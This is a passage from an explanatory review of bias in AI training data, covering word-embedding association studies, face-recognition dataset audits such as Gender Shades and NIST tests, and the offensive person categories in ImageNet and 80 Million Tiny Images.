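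Stereotypes explained the Google News associations even better than real workforce figures did. Garg and colleagues used crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each occupation seemed. When they predicted the associations from the ratings and the workforce figures together, only the ratings were a significant predictor. This suggests that news text reflects what people believe about occupations as well as who works in them. However, the two predictors overlap heavily, so the result does not prove that the workforce figures are irrelevant.

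Associations with adjectives have changed more than associations with occupations would suggest. Words for intelligence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", became more closely associated with women over the century, especially after the 1960s, while words for physical appearance showed no significant trend. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in 1920 but had dropped out of the top 100 by 1990. The adjectives most associated with Asian surnames included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910. By 1990 they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive", which match a newer stereotype. In the *New York Times*, words about Islam became more closely associated with words about terrorism after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after the attacks of September 2001.

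Researchers can check the results for occupations against the census, and the results for adjectives against psychologists' ratings from 1977 and 1990, but only for those decades. There is no comparable check on the adjectives of 1910, when the people who published books may not have shared the wider public's attitudes. Garg and colleagues also left out Black Americans, one of the most important groups, because they identified ethnic groups by surname, and Black and white Americans have largely the same surnames.

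### Naming a group and naming its members

WEAT produces one number for all the text in a collection, but people may write differently when they discuss a group by name than when they mention someone who belongs to it. Wang, Xue and Greenwald (2019) tried to separate these two kinds of writing in *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* Greenwald had led the creation of the IAT, and the design follows psychology's distinction between explicit and implicit bias.

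The researchers collected sentences that contained a pleasant or unpleasant word from the IAT lists. If a sentence also named a group, such as "African American", they counted it as evidence of explicit bias. If it instead used a word for a typical member of the group, such as a first name common among African Americans, they counted it as evidence of implicit bias. "Flower is not beautiful" would be explicit evidence about flowers, while "Rose is beautiful" would be implicit evidence.

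A sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a text is favourable, then scored each sentence 1 (positive), 0 (neutral) or −1 (negative). The bias between two groups is the difference between their average scores. If 40% of the sentences about one group are positive and 20% negative, its average is 0.2. If another group has 30% and 25%, its average is 0.05, and the bias is 0.15 in favour of the first. The classifier is useful because a sentence can contain a pleasant word but express an unfavourable opinion, as in "This rose is not beautiful at all".

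The experiment covered 99 million sentences from English Wikipedia, 100 million from Twitter, 7 million from Chinese Wikipedia and 77 million from Weibo, a Chinese social network. In English Wikipedia, sentences that named the groups were more favourable to African Americans, while sentences with names typical of each group were more favourable to European Americans, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0001). The two measures also pointed in opposite directions on Twitter, but the gap was smaller. In the Chinese collections, they pointed in opposite directions for China and America, but not for African Americans and European Americans. For flowers and insects, and for instruments and weapons, the two measures mostly differed less.

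Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to social pressure. In their account, encyclopedia writers adapt what they say about a sensitive group to mainstream values but take less care with sentences about individuals. This fits the smaller gap on Twitter, where that pressure is weaker. But the sentences also differ in topic, and the experiment did not match them on it. An article that uses the term "African American" may be about civil rights or cultural achievements, while a sentence with a first name may be about a boxer's defeat or a character's death in a film. This difference could produce a gap in sentiment even if no writer were hiding a preference.

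The classifier could also be a source of error. If it has learned to give lower scores to sentences with African American names, as in the film-review example, it would itself create the bias that the researchers attribute to Wikipedia's writers. They tried a second classifier, and the conclusions held in about 90% of 10,000 trials on English Wikipedia, but both classifiers could have the same bias. The choice of names mattered less, since the Wikipedia conclusions held in every trial with random subsets of the original names. This suggests that the results don't depend on a few individual names, but the test would not detect a problem common to the whole list.

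The paper shows the size of each bias only in a bar chart, which makes it hard to judge whether the gaps are large enough to matter. With nearly 98,000 Wikipedia sentences naming the two groups and 1.87 million containing typical names, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Wang and colleagues also removed the explicit sentences and ran WEAT on the remaining text. To their surprise, the results did not always agree with the implicit bias they had found from sentiment. They suggested that WEAT may have measured attitudes to the names rather than to the groups, and left this question for later work.

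The experiment is still useful to anyone auditing a dataset, because it shows that searching for a group's name can give the opposite result from searching for its members. Wang and colleagues use "explicit" in a different sense from the one earlier sections apply to datasets. They count a polite sentence that names African Americans as explicit, and the skew they found among such sentences is visible only in averages.

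### Tracing an association to documents

An engineer who finds a stereotype in an embedding may want to know which texts put it there. The direct method would be to remove one document, rebuild the embedding and measure the change:

contribution of a document = effect size with the document − effect size without it.

Retraining a GloVe model without each article in turn would take far too long for a large newspaper archive. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) estimated the effect of removing a document without retraining. Removing a document changes only the counts for the words it contains, so they estimated how the vectors of those words would shift and held the rest of the model fixed. They needed these estimates only for the words used in the WEAT.

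The researchers applied the method to 20 years of *New York Times* articles, in which male words were associated with science and female words with the arts (effect size 1.14). To check the method's estimates, they removed sets of articles, rebuilt the embedding several times and compared the actual change in the association with the predicted one. The predictions explained at least 98.5% of the variation in every configuration, but understated the change when the association reversed.

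Most articles had almost no effect on the association. But when the researchers removed the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the archive, the association reversed, and science became more closely linked with female words. In a word2vec embedding, removing the top 10,000 articles, less than 1% of the archive, cut the effect size from 1.35 to 0.11. The embeddings performed as well as before on a standard test of analogies.

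Many of the influential articles were about male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries and a report headlined "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", which listed almost only men. The bias comes from how many more such articles the newspaper published about men, even when each article is accurate and unprejudiced. An article about the gap in pay and recognition between men and women in astronomy was among those that weakened the association. Some of the most influential articles contained only words related to the science and arts words in the test, so a search for the test words would have missed them.

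Brunet and colleagues found that rare words explain why so few articles were needed to reverse the result. Many of the influential articles concerned astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few sentences, so a handful of articles can change it, and WEAT gives it the same weight as a common word. The reversal therefore does not necessarily mean that a few articles contain most of a newspaper's gender bias. Someone could make a collection look unbiased by removing a few well-chosen articles, while leaving most of its writing about men and women unchanged.

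### Analogies, word lists and rare words

The most famous examples of bias in embeddings are among the least reliable. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out that the standard software for analogies never returns a word that appears in the question. It cannot return "doctor" for "man is to doctor as woman is to …", for example. They removed the restriction and repeated the queries on the Google News embedding.

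| Question | With the restriction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column does not show that the embedding is unbiased, because the result of the arithmetic is usually closest to the word it started from. Without the restriction, the software also tends to answer that man is to king as woman is to king, and its accuracy on a standard test falls from 74% to 21%. The answer "doctor" is therefore weak evidence of equality, and "nurse" is also weak evidence of a stereotype.

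Bolukbasi and colleagues' procedure for generating pairs also effectively prevents a word from being paired with itself, because two identical words score zero. Its output depends on its settings. They kept only words from the 50,000 most frequent in the embedding, which excluded "gynecologist", at position 51,839. With their settings, the program completes the doctor analogy with "midwife". With a smaller vocabulary it gives "nurse", and with a stricter limit on how far apart the two words may be, it can give "doctors".

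Researchers' expectations also distort findings. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round, and the embedding had actually returned "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had looked through the top answers for biased ones and found some despite the mistake. Later versions of the paper corrected the error, but several of the analogies they reported were still not the embedding's first answer.

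WEAT avoids this kind of selection by averaging over whole lists, but someone has to choose the lists. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected word lists from earlier research and tried them on three English text collections. They found that the lists contain their own social biases, which affect the measurements, and that researchers often reuse a list in a new setting without checking that it still fits. Many of the names in Caliskan's lists, for instance, have other meanings, such as "Jasmine", which is also a flower, and "frank", which is also an adjective.

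Ethayarajh and colleagues give an extreme example. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". Both results have WEAT's maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of zero. With one word in each target set, the effect size is always 2 or −2 and the p-value is always 0 or 0.5, because there are only two ways to divide two words. The example therefore shows a problem with tiny lists and is little evidence about Caliskan's, which had between six and 32 words in each target set. But a result that reverses when the attribute words are replaced with near-synonyms is a problem for lists of any size.

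Word frequency can also distort measured associations, because common words have longer vectors in many embeddings and the cosine divides by length. Suppose a neutral word with a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 2 with both a rare word of length 4 and a common word of length 5. Its cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, so it seems more closely associated with the rare word. The error cancels out between two target sets only if both are equally associated with the attribute words. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, so gender tests are less affected than tests with lists of pleasant and unpleasant words.

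This matters most for the results on race. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare, even in 840 billion words. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) reviews evidence that the rarer a minority group's names are in a collection, the more bias WEAT tends to find against them. Its analysis found that negative bias in regional text predicts racial animus, but only through the frequency of the names. The score of 1.41 for names by race may therefore reflect how seldom people wrote about African Americans as well as what they wrote. Either cause can lead a program that uses the embedding to treat the names differently, but the remedies differ. Adding ordinary text about more people could help with rarity but would do little about hostile descriptions.

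### Associations and attitudes

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that all the implicit biases psychologists measure may be reflected in the statistics of language, and that people may acquire prejudice partly by learning to speak. Their results are consistent with this, but also with people writing down prejudices they had acquired elsewhere. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis for others to rule out.

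It is also unclear whose attitude an embedding would represent. An IAT score comes from one person, and psychologists can average the scores of a chosen sample. A web collection mixes the work of unknown writers who represent no particular population, and prolific writers count for far more than others. Caliskan and colleagues compare their measure to the average over everyone who contributed, which cannot show how much individuals differ. The comparison is also inexact because people do not endorse every association they write down. An article condemning the belief that women are bad at mathematics still puts "women", "bad" and "mathematics" close together.

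Researchers can test whether text reflects people's attitudes by comparing it with measurements of those attitudes. In *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, Bhatia and Walasek (2023) did this with large samples of participants. Such comparisons can show that language is informative about a population's attitudes on average, but they cannot show that a particular archive, with its own writers and subjects, expresses the attitudes of its writers or readers.

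Association scores also poorly predict how software will behave. The 2022 paper on racial animus cites research in which the bias measured in an embedding did not meaningfully correlate with the bias of the applications built on it. An employer who wants to know whether a CV-reading program marks down women has to test the program itself, for example by changing only the name on a CV.

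## Face photograph collections

Many widely used face datasets consist of photographs that were already online, often of celebrities or other people in the news. Labeled Faces in the Wild, from the late 2000s, contains 13,233 images from news websites. Its makers kept faces that a face-detection program found in the photographs. The dataset therefore reflects whom journalists photograph and any tendency of the program to miss certain faces. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the dataset is 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

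Labeled Faces in the Wild became the standard test of face recognition, which here means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2014 the developers of one system reported 97.35% accuracy on it, without separate figures by race or sex. In a test with the same racial mix as this dataset, a program that made no mistakes on white faces could fail on 16% of other faces and still score 97.35%.

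In 2015 the US government released IJB-A, a set of photographs of public figures intended to be more geographically diverse. To limit bias, its makers did not use a face detector to choose the images. The set still contained few people with dark skin.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru measured the demographic composition of IJB-A and of Adience, a 2014 collection of Flickr photographs for testing programs that guess a person's sex and age. They recorded skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and people who identify as Black in the United States vary widely in skin tone. One of them labelled one photograph of each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which researchers also use for skin images in medicine. They grouped types I–III as lighter and IV–VI as darker. The grouping reduces the effect of small labelling errors, but confusing types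 III and IV still puts a person in the wrong group.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women.

Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose these countries because women held a relatively high share of the seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, and the researchers inferred each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial software that labels faces as male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

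| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 100% |
| Share of Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Share of parliament portraits | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Microsoft error rate | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ error rate | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
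| IBM error rate | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, who made up about a fifth of the portraits but 61–72% of the errors. The overall error rate is an average of the four groups' rates, weighted by their shares of the test. For Microsoft this gives

0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% ≈ 6.3%.

If the test had the same mix of people as IJB-A, the calculation would be

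0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%.

On a collection with the same mix of faces as IJB-A, Microsoft's software would appear almost 98% accurate while still misclassifying one in five darker-skinned women. IBM's overall error rate would fall from 12.1% to about 5.1%. A company that tested only on such a collection, and looked only at the overall error rate, could easily miss the failures on darker-skinned women.

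Differences between countries' photographs might have caused some of the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and vary less in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included people of both skin groups. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Image quality probably doesn't explain most of the gap, then, though the South African portraits included only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

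*Gender Shades* found that two public collections, IJB-A and Adience, contained few darker-skinned women, and that three commercial programs often misclassified such women. The study is often cited as evidence that skewed training data caused these errors, but it did not test this. The companies did not disclose their training data, and nothing in the study connects their programs to either collection. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that dark skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data.

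A shortage of darker-skinned people in the training data is a plausible cause, but it does not explain every result. Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, compared with 6.0% of lighter-skinned women. Its software may have labelled doubtful faces as male, which would produce many errors on women and very few on men. Each company set its own cut-off between "male" and "female", and customers could not change it to test this explanation.

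### Official tests since 2018

These error rates are for software from 2017, and the companies' later products may perform very differently. The main official tests now measure face recognition, so they do not directly update the results from *Gender Shades*.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit, reported in 2019 that most face recognition algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. Its continuing programme, described in *FRTE Demographics*, separates two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person, and depends heavily on image quality. For example, a camera that underexposes dark skin can raise the false negative rate for dark-skinned people. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and happens even when the photographs are excellent.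 NIST says that false positives can be more common for a group under-represented in the training images.

NIST still found disparities between demographic groups in its September 2026 update, as Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*. In NIST's tests of software that estimates people's ages, disparities and average errors were falling among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

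British police run about 25,000 searches a month to compare images of unknown people with some 19 million custody photographs. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory found that the search algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database, but that "in a limited set of circumstances" it was more likely to include the wrong people from some groups in its results.

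Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. At those rates, about 4 in 10,000 searches for white people who are not in the database would produce a false match, compared with 990 in 10,000 for Black women. However, a news report in the AI Incident Database says that these figures came from tests at a lower setting. Trained staff also check every match before an investigation relies on it.

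The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant demographic variation at some settings. Large gaps in false matches can therefore be avoided, at least under test conditions. Neither algorithm's results show how much of the difference came from training data.

### Balanced training sets

Researchers can test the role of training data by training their own models. If women's higher error rates came only from a shortage of women's photographs, a model trained on equal numbers of women and men should recognise both equally well. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, using two large collections of photographs from the web, VGGFace2 and MS1MV2. Men made up 59.7% of the people in VGGFace2, and about 73% of the people in MS1MV2 whose sex a classifier could determine with reasonable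 consistency.

The researchers made seven versions of each collection, ranging from all women to all men. They trained three models on each version, one for each of three training objectives, making 42 models in all. To compare the sexes, they set each model's threshold so that it wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of photographs of different people. They then counted how many pairs of photographs of the same person it matched.

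With balanced training data, the models were more accurate for men in 22 of 24 comparisons. One of the other two was a tie in which the model rejected nearly every correct pair. The table shows results for white people in the MORPH test collection, from models trained on MS1MV2 with the training objective that gave the highest accuracy. The five training sets were the same size.

| Women in the training set | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Men's advantage (percentage points) |
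|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 |
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 |

Leaving either sex out of the training data made the model much worse at recognising that sex. But women had to make up more than half the photographs for accuracy on women to come close to accuracy on men. With this collection and training objective, the gap was smallest in all four test groups when the training set was 75% women. (The paper's abstract contradicts these results, stating that a mostly male training set minimises the gap.) However, training on 75% women did not generally give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average.

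The method of balancing also matters. To balance the full MS1MV2 collection by sex, Albiero and colleagues removed about 37,000 men. In the MORPH test, this lowered the best model's accuracy from 99.81% to 99.65% for white men and from 99.39% to 99.09% for white women. Deleting photographs of the larger group can therefore reduce accuracy for the smaller group too, because photographs of men also help a model learn to tell women's faces apart. The experiment did not test adding photographs of 37,000 more women instead.

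Experiments with race also show that leaving a group out of the training data seriously harms accuracy for that group. *Frequency Matters* (2025) trained models on a collection balanced across four ethnic groups and then on versions with one group missing. Without African faces, accuracy on pairs of African faces fell from 92.92% to 80.25%. Removing white faces made the differences between groups smaller, but mainly because the model got much worse at recognising white people. Because a gap can shrink when accuracy falls, tests need to report each group's accuracy as well as the difference.

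*SynthFaces* (2026) found a similar trade-off with half a million artificial faces designed to be demographically balanced. A model trained on these faces performed more equally across racial groups than one trained on a rival dataset, Vec2Face, but was less accurate overall. Averaged over five tests, the ratio used to measure racial inequality was 1.097 for the first model and 1.531 for the second, where 1 means all groups fare equally.

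Equal numbers of people in each category may also fail to balance a collection, because people in the same category can look very different. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) scores how strongly each image resembles several ethnic groups instead of assigning it to one. In its experiments, collections with equal numbers from each group could still be unbalanced by this measure.

Part of the remaining accuracy gap between men and women comes from the photographs used for testing. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found that the software tends to score photographs of the same woman as less similar than photographs of the same man, which causes missed matches. It also tends to score photographs of different women as more similar than photographs of different men, which causes false matches. Both problems persisted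 when the researchers used only neutral expressions, and when they removed images in which hair or a hat partly covered the forehead.

*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes an experiment that largely explains why face recognition misses more matches for women than for men. In most of the MORPH photographs of women, the face filled 25–45% of the image, compared with 45–70% for men. Women's hairstyles more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, and women tend to have smaller faces. The researchers masked the outer part of every image and paired each woman's photograph with a man's that showed a similar area of face. Missed matches then became as rare for women as for men, or slightly rarer, among both Black and white Americans. A much smaller gap remained in a set of Asian celebrities.

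The model in this experiment had learned from a collection with too few women, yet the gap in missed matches disappeared for two of the three groups without retraining. False matches remained more common for women, so visible face area explains only part of the difference. The review also compared men and women with similar face widths, heights and proportions, and found that none of these accounted for the gap.

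### Women shown as younger than men

A collection with equal numbers of women and men can still portray them differently. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, the film database IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. Women looked younger than men in every collection.

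For the Google and Wikipedia images, the researchers searched for 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the age and sex of each face. Because these judgements could be biased, for instance if cosmetics made women look younger, the researchers also used collections of celebrity photographs with known ages. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men on IMDb, 5.4 years in Google images and 3.3 years on Wikipedia.

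The same pattern appeared in three datasets that developers use to train and test face software. In UTK, a varied collection of faces from the web, women were 5.1 years younger than men on average. Adience and Labeled Faces in the Wild use coarser age scales, on which the gaps were 0.18 and 0.84. The study's test statistics imply a barely noticeable difference of roughly 0.1 standard deviations in Adience, 0.3 in UTK and a large difference of 0.9 in Labeled Faces in the Wild. According to the study, computer programs estimated the ages in all three datasets, so some of the gap could reflect the programs' errors.

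US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women since 2009, and no correlation between the share of women in an occupation and its median age. In sales, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but men were older in the Google images. The images also reversed the real age difference in production and service jobs.

Several of the correlations in the study are very small:

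| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Age differences between the sexes in Google images and in the census, by industry | 0.13 |
| An occupation's status and how much older men look in its images | 0.08 |
| An occupation's prestige and how much older men look | 0.11 |
| An occupation's median earnings and how much older men look | 0.11 |
| An occupation's gender pay gap and how much older men look | 0.04 |

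The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other explains. A correlation of 0.11 corresponds to about 1%, and 0.04 to less than 0.2%. The claim that the age gap is greatest in well-paid, high-status jobs is therefore true only as a weak average tendency. The p-values are small partly because the samples are large. The comparisons with earnings and the pay gap also count each occupation once for every year from 2015 to 2022, so the data points are not independent.

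The 0.13 correlation with the census has a different meaning, because a weak correlation is what one would expect if the images distort reality. It is also limited evidence. The census data did not give age and sex together for individual occupations, so the researchers had to compare whole industries, which can contain very different jobs.

How accurate these photographs are depends on what they are meant to represent. If they are meant to represent the American workforce, the women in them are too young. The IMDb photographs may be a fairly accurate record of famous people in the media, because the ages are real and the film industry may give younger women more exposure. If a developer uses such photographs to represent people in general, the industry's preferences become a bias in the training data. Online material can also distort one fact about work while accurately reflecting another.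 For example, word embeddings matched women's share of different occupations quite closely.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such pictures influence people. They asked 459 Americans to search Google for images, some of occupations and others, as a comparison group, of unrelated things such as apples. After uploading a picture of a woman in an occupation, participants estimated the average age of its workers to be 1.75 years lower than the comparison group did, and after uploading a picture of a man, 0.64 years higher. Pictures can therefore spread the association between gender and age, at least for a short time.

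The study found a similar pattern in text. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write CVs for 54 occupations. CVs with female names described people 1.6 years younger, with 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience, than those with male names. When ChatGPT scored the CVs, it rated older men highest, although it scored young women above young men. The source of the bias is uncertain, as it is for the commercial software in *Gender Shades*. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* notes that secrecy about training makes it nearly impossible to know exactly how such models acquire bias.

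### Consent and self-reported attributes

In nearly all these collections, someone other than the person in the photograph decided that person's sex, age or skin type. Guilbeault and colleagues let their coders label a face as non-binary, but the coders did so in only 2% of cases. The researchers left these labels out of the main analysis and collected new ones until every face was labeled male or female. Albiero and colleagues left 3,680 people out of their subsets of MS1MV2 because the classifier labeled their sex inconsistently. Faces that are hard to classify are thus the most likely to be left out of a study of bias.

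Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Alice Xiang and colleagues presented in *Nature* in November 2025, contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants were paid, consented to the use of their images and can withdraw them later. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry.

Self-reporting lets researchers test a program on people whom an observer would have put in the wrong group, and compare its age estimates with real ages. It can also help explain errors. Sony's researchers found that some models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced this partly to their more varied hairstyles. This fits the finding that women's hairstyles account for many missed matches.

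For other questions, an observer's judgement may be more useful than self-reported race. If a camera underexposes dark skin, the error depends on a person's appearance, not the ancestry they report. Self-reported race also depends on the categories used where the person lives. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face recognition benchmark, uses self-declared race or colour, and its groups may not correspond to American ones. A thorough test would therefore record both how people describe themselves and measurable features such as skin tone.

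Requiring consent also limits the size of a collection. MS1MV2 has about 5.8 million images, more than 500 times as many as Sony's FHIBE. FHIBE is large enough to reveal many differences between groups, but training a face recognition model from scratch would take far more photographs.

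## ImageNet and other hand-labelled image collections

To train programs that recognise objects of every kind, such as dogs, bicycles and bars of soap, researchers built large collections of pictures, each labelled with the name of something it shows. The most influential is ImageNet, which its creators presented in 2009. It grew to 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, while the collections commonly used before it had only tens of thousands of images. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto easily won a contest based on part of ImageNet, a win that many people regard as a turning point in AI. By November 2024 the original ImageNet paper had more than 76,000 citations, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

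### From dictionary entries to labelled pictures

ImageNet's creators took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. Like a dictionary, it includes insults, which make poor labels for photographs. ImageNet's creators removed categories whose definitions contained words such as "offensive" or "slur". Yang, Qinami and colleagues, who included several of ImageNet's creators, found in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) that this filter missed many other offensive categories.

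The creators then entered each category's name into search engines, which at the time relied mostly on captions and tags. Search engines favour the most distinctive pictures of a subject. Most of the pictures for "Bahamian" showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

Only about 10% of search results were accurate, so the creators hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check over 160 million candidate images. Each worker saw a category, its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. People tend to say that a picture matches, especially when it fits a stereotype. The creators required more agreement between workers for difficult categories, but they didn't ask workers whether the category was a reasonable label for a stranger.

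### The person categories

ImageNet's labels for people are a clear case of explicit bias in an image dataset. *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen, describes a photograph of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", a young man drinking beer labelled "alcoholic", and a young woman lying on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac". Other categories are racist or misogynistic slurs. To show what a model could learn from these labels, Crawford and Paglen released ImageNet Roulette, a program trained only on the person categories, which assigned one of them to any face a visitor uploaded.

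Yang and colleagues reviewed all 2,832 person categories. Twelve graduate students first marked those that were offensive or could cause offence. Crowdworkers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining category, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The researchers recommended against training models on categories that scored below 4.

| Result of the review | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
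| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The counts in the research team's summary imply that the students judged 438 of the unsafe categories inherently offensive and 1,155 merely "sensitive". Sensitive categories, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", could offend if a program applied them to the wrong person. Twelve students from one department cannot settle what is offensive, and the researchers invited the public to report more categories. The ratings of how easy each category is to picture are also imperfect. "Daughter" scored 5.0, probably because people pictured their own daughters, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is someone's daughter.

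One experiment in the review shows why a model's accuracy cannot justify a label. The researchers trained a program to sort photographs into 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories that were easy to picture and 53.0% for those that were hard to picture, while random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. The program reached 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts. A program can predict a category well by learning what search engines return for the word.

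The pictures in the remaining categories are also implicitly biased. Yang and colleagues had workers record the apparent skin colour of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 categories. On average, 6.2% of the pictures showed someone with dark skin, but the share was 66.4% for "rapper" and 34.5% for "basketball player".

According to The Art Newspaper (2019), Crawford and Paglen welcomed the review as a first step but doubted that removing categories would resolve the deeper problems. In their essay, they object to the whole practice of assigning people to categories by appearance. Their objection is convincing for "debtor" or "snob", which no photograph can establish, but less convincing for "swimmer", a label that Yang and colleagues suggest could help safety monitors at a pool. Yang and colleagues accept part of the objection. They call a label "safe" only in the sense that the word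 is inoffensive, and don't claim that a program can or should infer it from a picture.

### Few person categories in the common version

Most research on ImageNet uses only the 1,000 categories that its creators selected for the annual contest. Three of these describe people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. A model trained to choose among the 1,000 categories cannot label anyone a loser. ImageNet Roulette could because Crawford and Paglen deliberately trained it on the part of the dataset that most researchers ignored. The insulting labels were unjust to the people in the photographs and are strong evidence of bias in the full dataset, but only weak evidence that ordinary image software applied such labels to its users.

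The labels spread to at least one other dataset. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy", in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of about 18 million images.

The 1,000-category version also contains many people who happened to be near the labelled object, such as a barber's chair or a bottle of beer. Prabhu and Birhane ran face-analysis software on it and found faces in 83,436 images. The software classified 73,746 people as men, with an average age of 33.2, and 26,840 as women, with an average age of 25.6. Women look younger than men in other online collections too, though software errors may account for some of the gap in ImageNet. The software also missed many faces. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, by Yang, Yau and colleagues, reports that when ImageNet's maintainers marked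 the faces themselves, they found them in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total.

Prabhu and Birhane also confirmed 62 pornographic or voyeuristic images outside the person categories, in clothing categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". Some were taken up women's skirts. Using a face search engine, the researchers easily found the real names of people in such pictures, including teachers and doctors.

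### Withdrawals and surviving copies

Prabhu and Birhane's audit had its greatest effect on 80 Million Tiny Images, an older collection from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University. Its makers also used nouns from WordNet but gathered the pictures automatically. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, and other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester", according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*.

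The makers took the collection offline in mid-2020 and apologised. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they explained that manual checking could not guarantee the removal of every offensive image, because there were so many images, each only 32 by 32 pixels. They asked researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. CIFAR-10, a popular test set, uses some of the same pictures, but its makers labelled them independently, so it did not inherit the slurs.

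ImageNet's maintainers blocked downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, during their review. In March 2021 they announced that they had removed 2,702 person categories (ImageNet, 2021). The unsafe and hard-to-picture categories in the published review add up to 2,674, and the maintainers did not explain the difference in their announcement. They kept the 1,000 contest categories but made a version of the contest images with blurred faces, which they found worked almost as well for training and testing. They told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the original contest images with the blurred ones.

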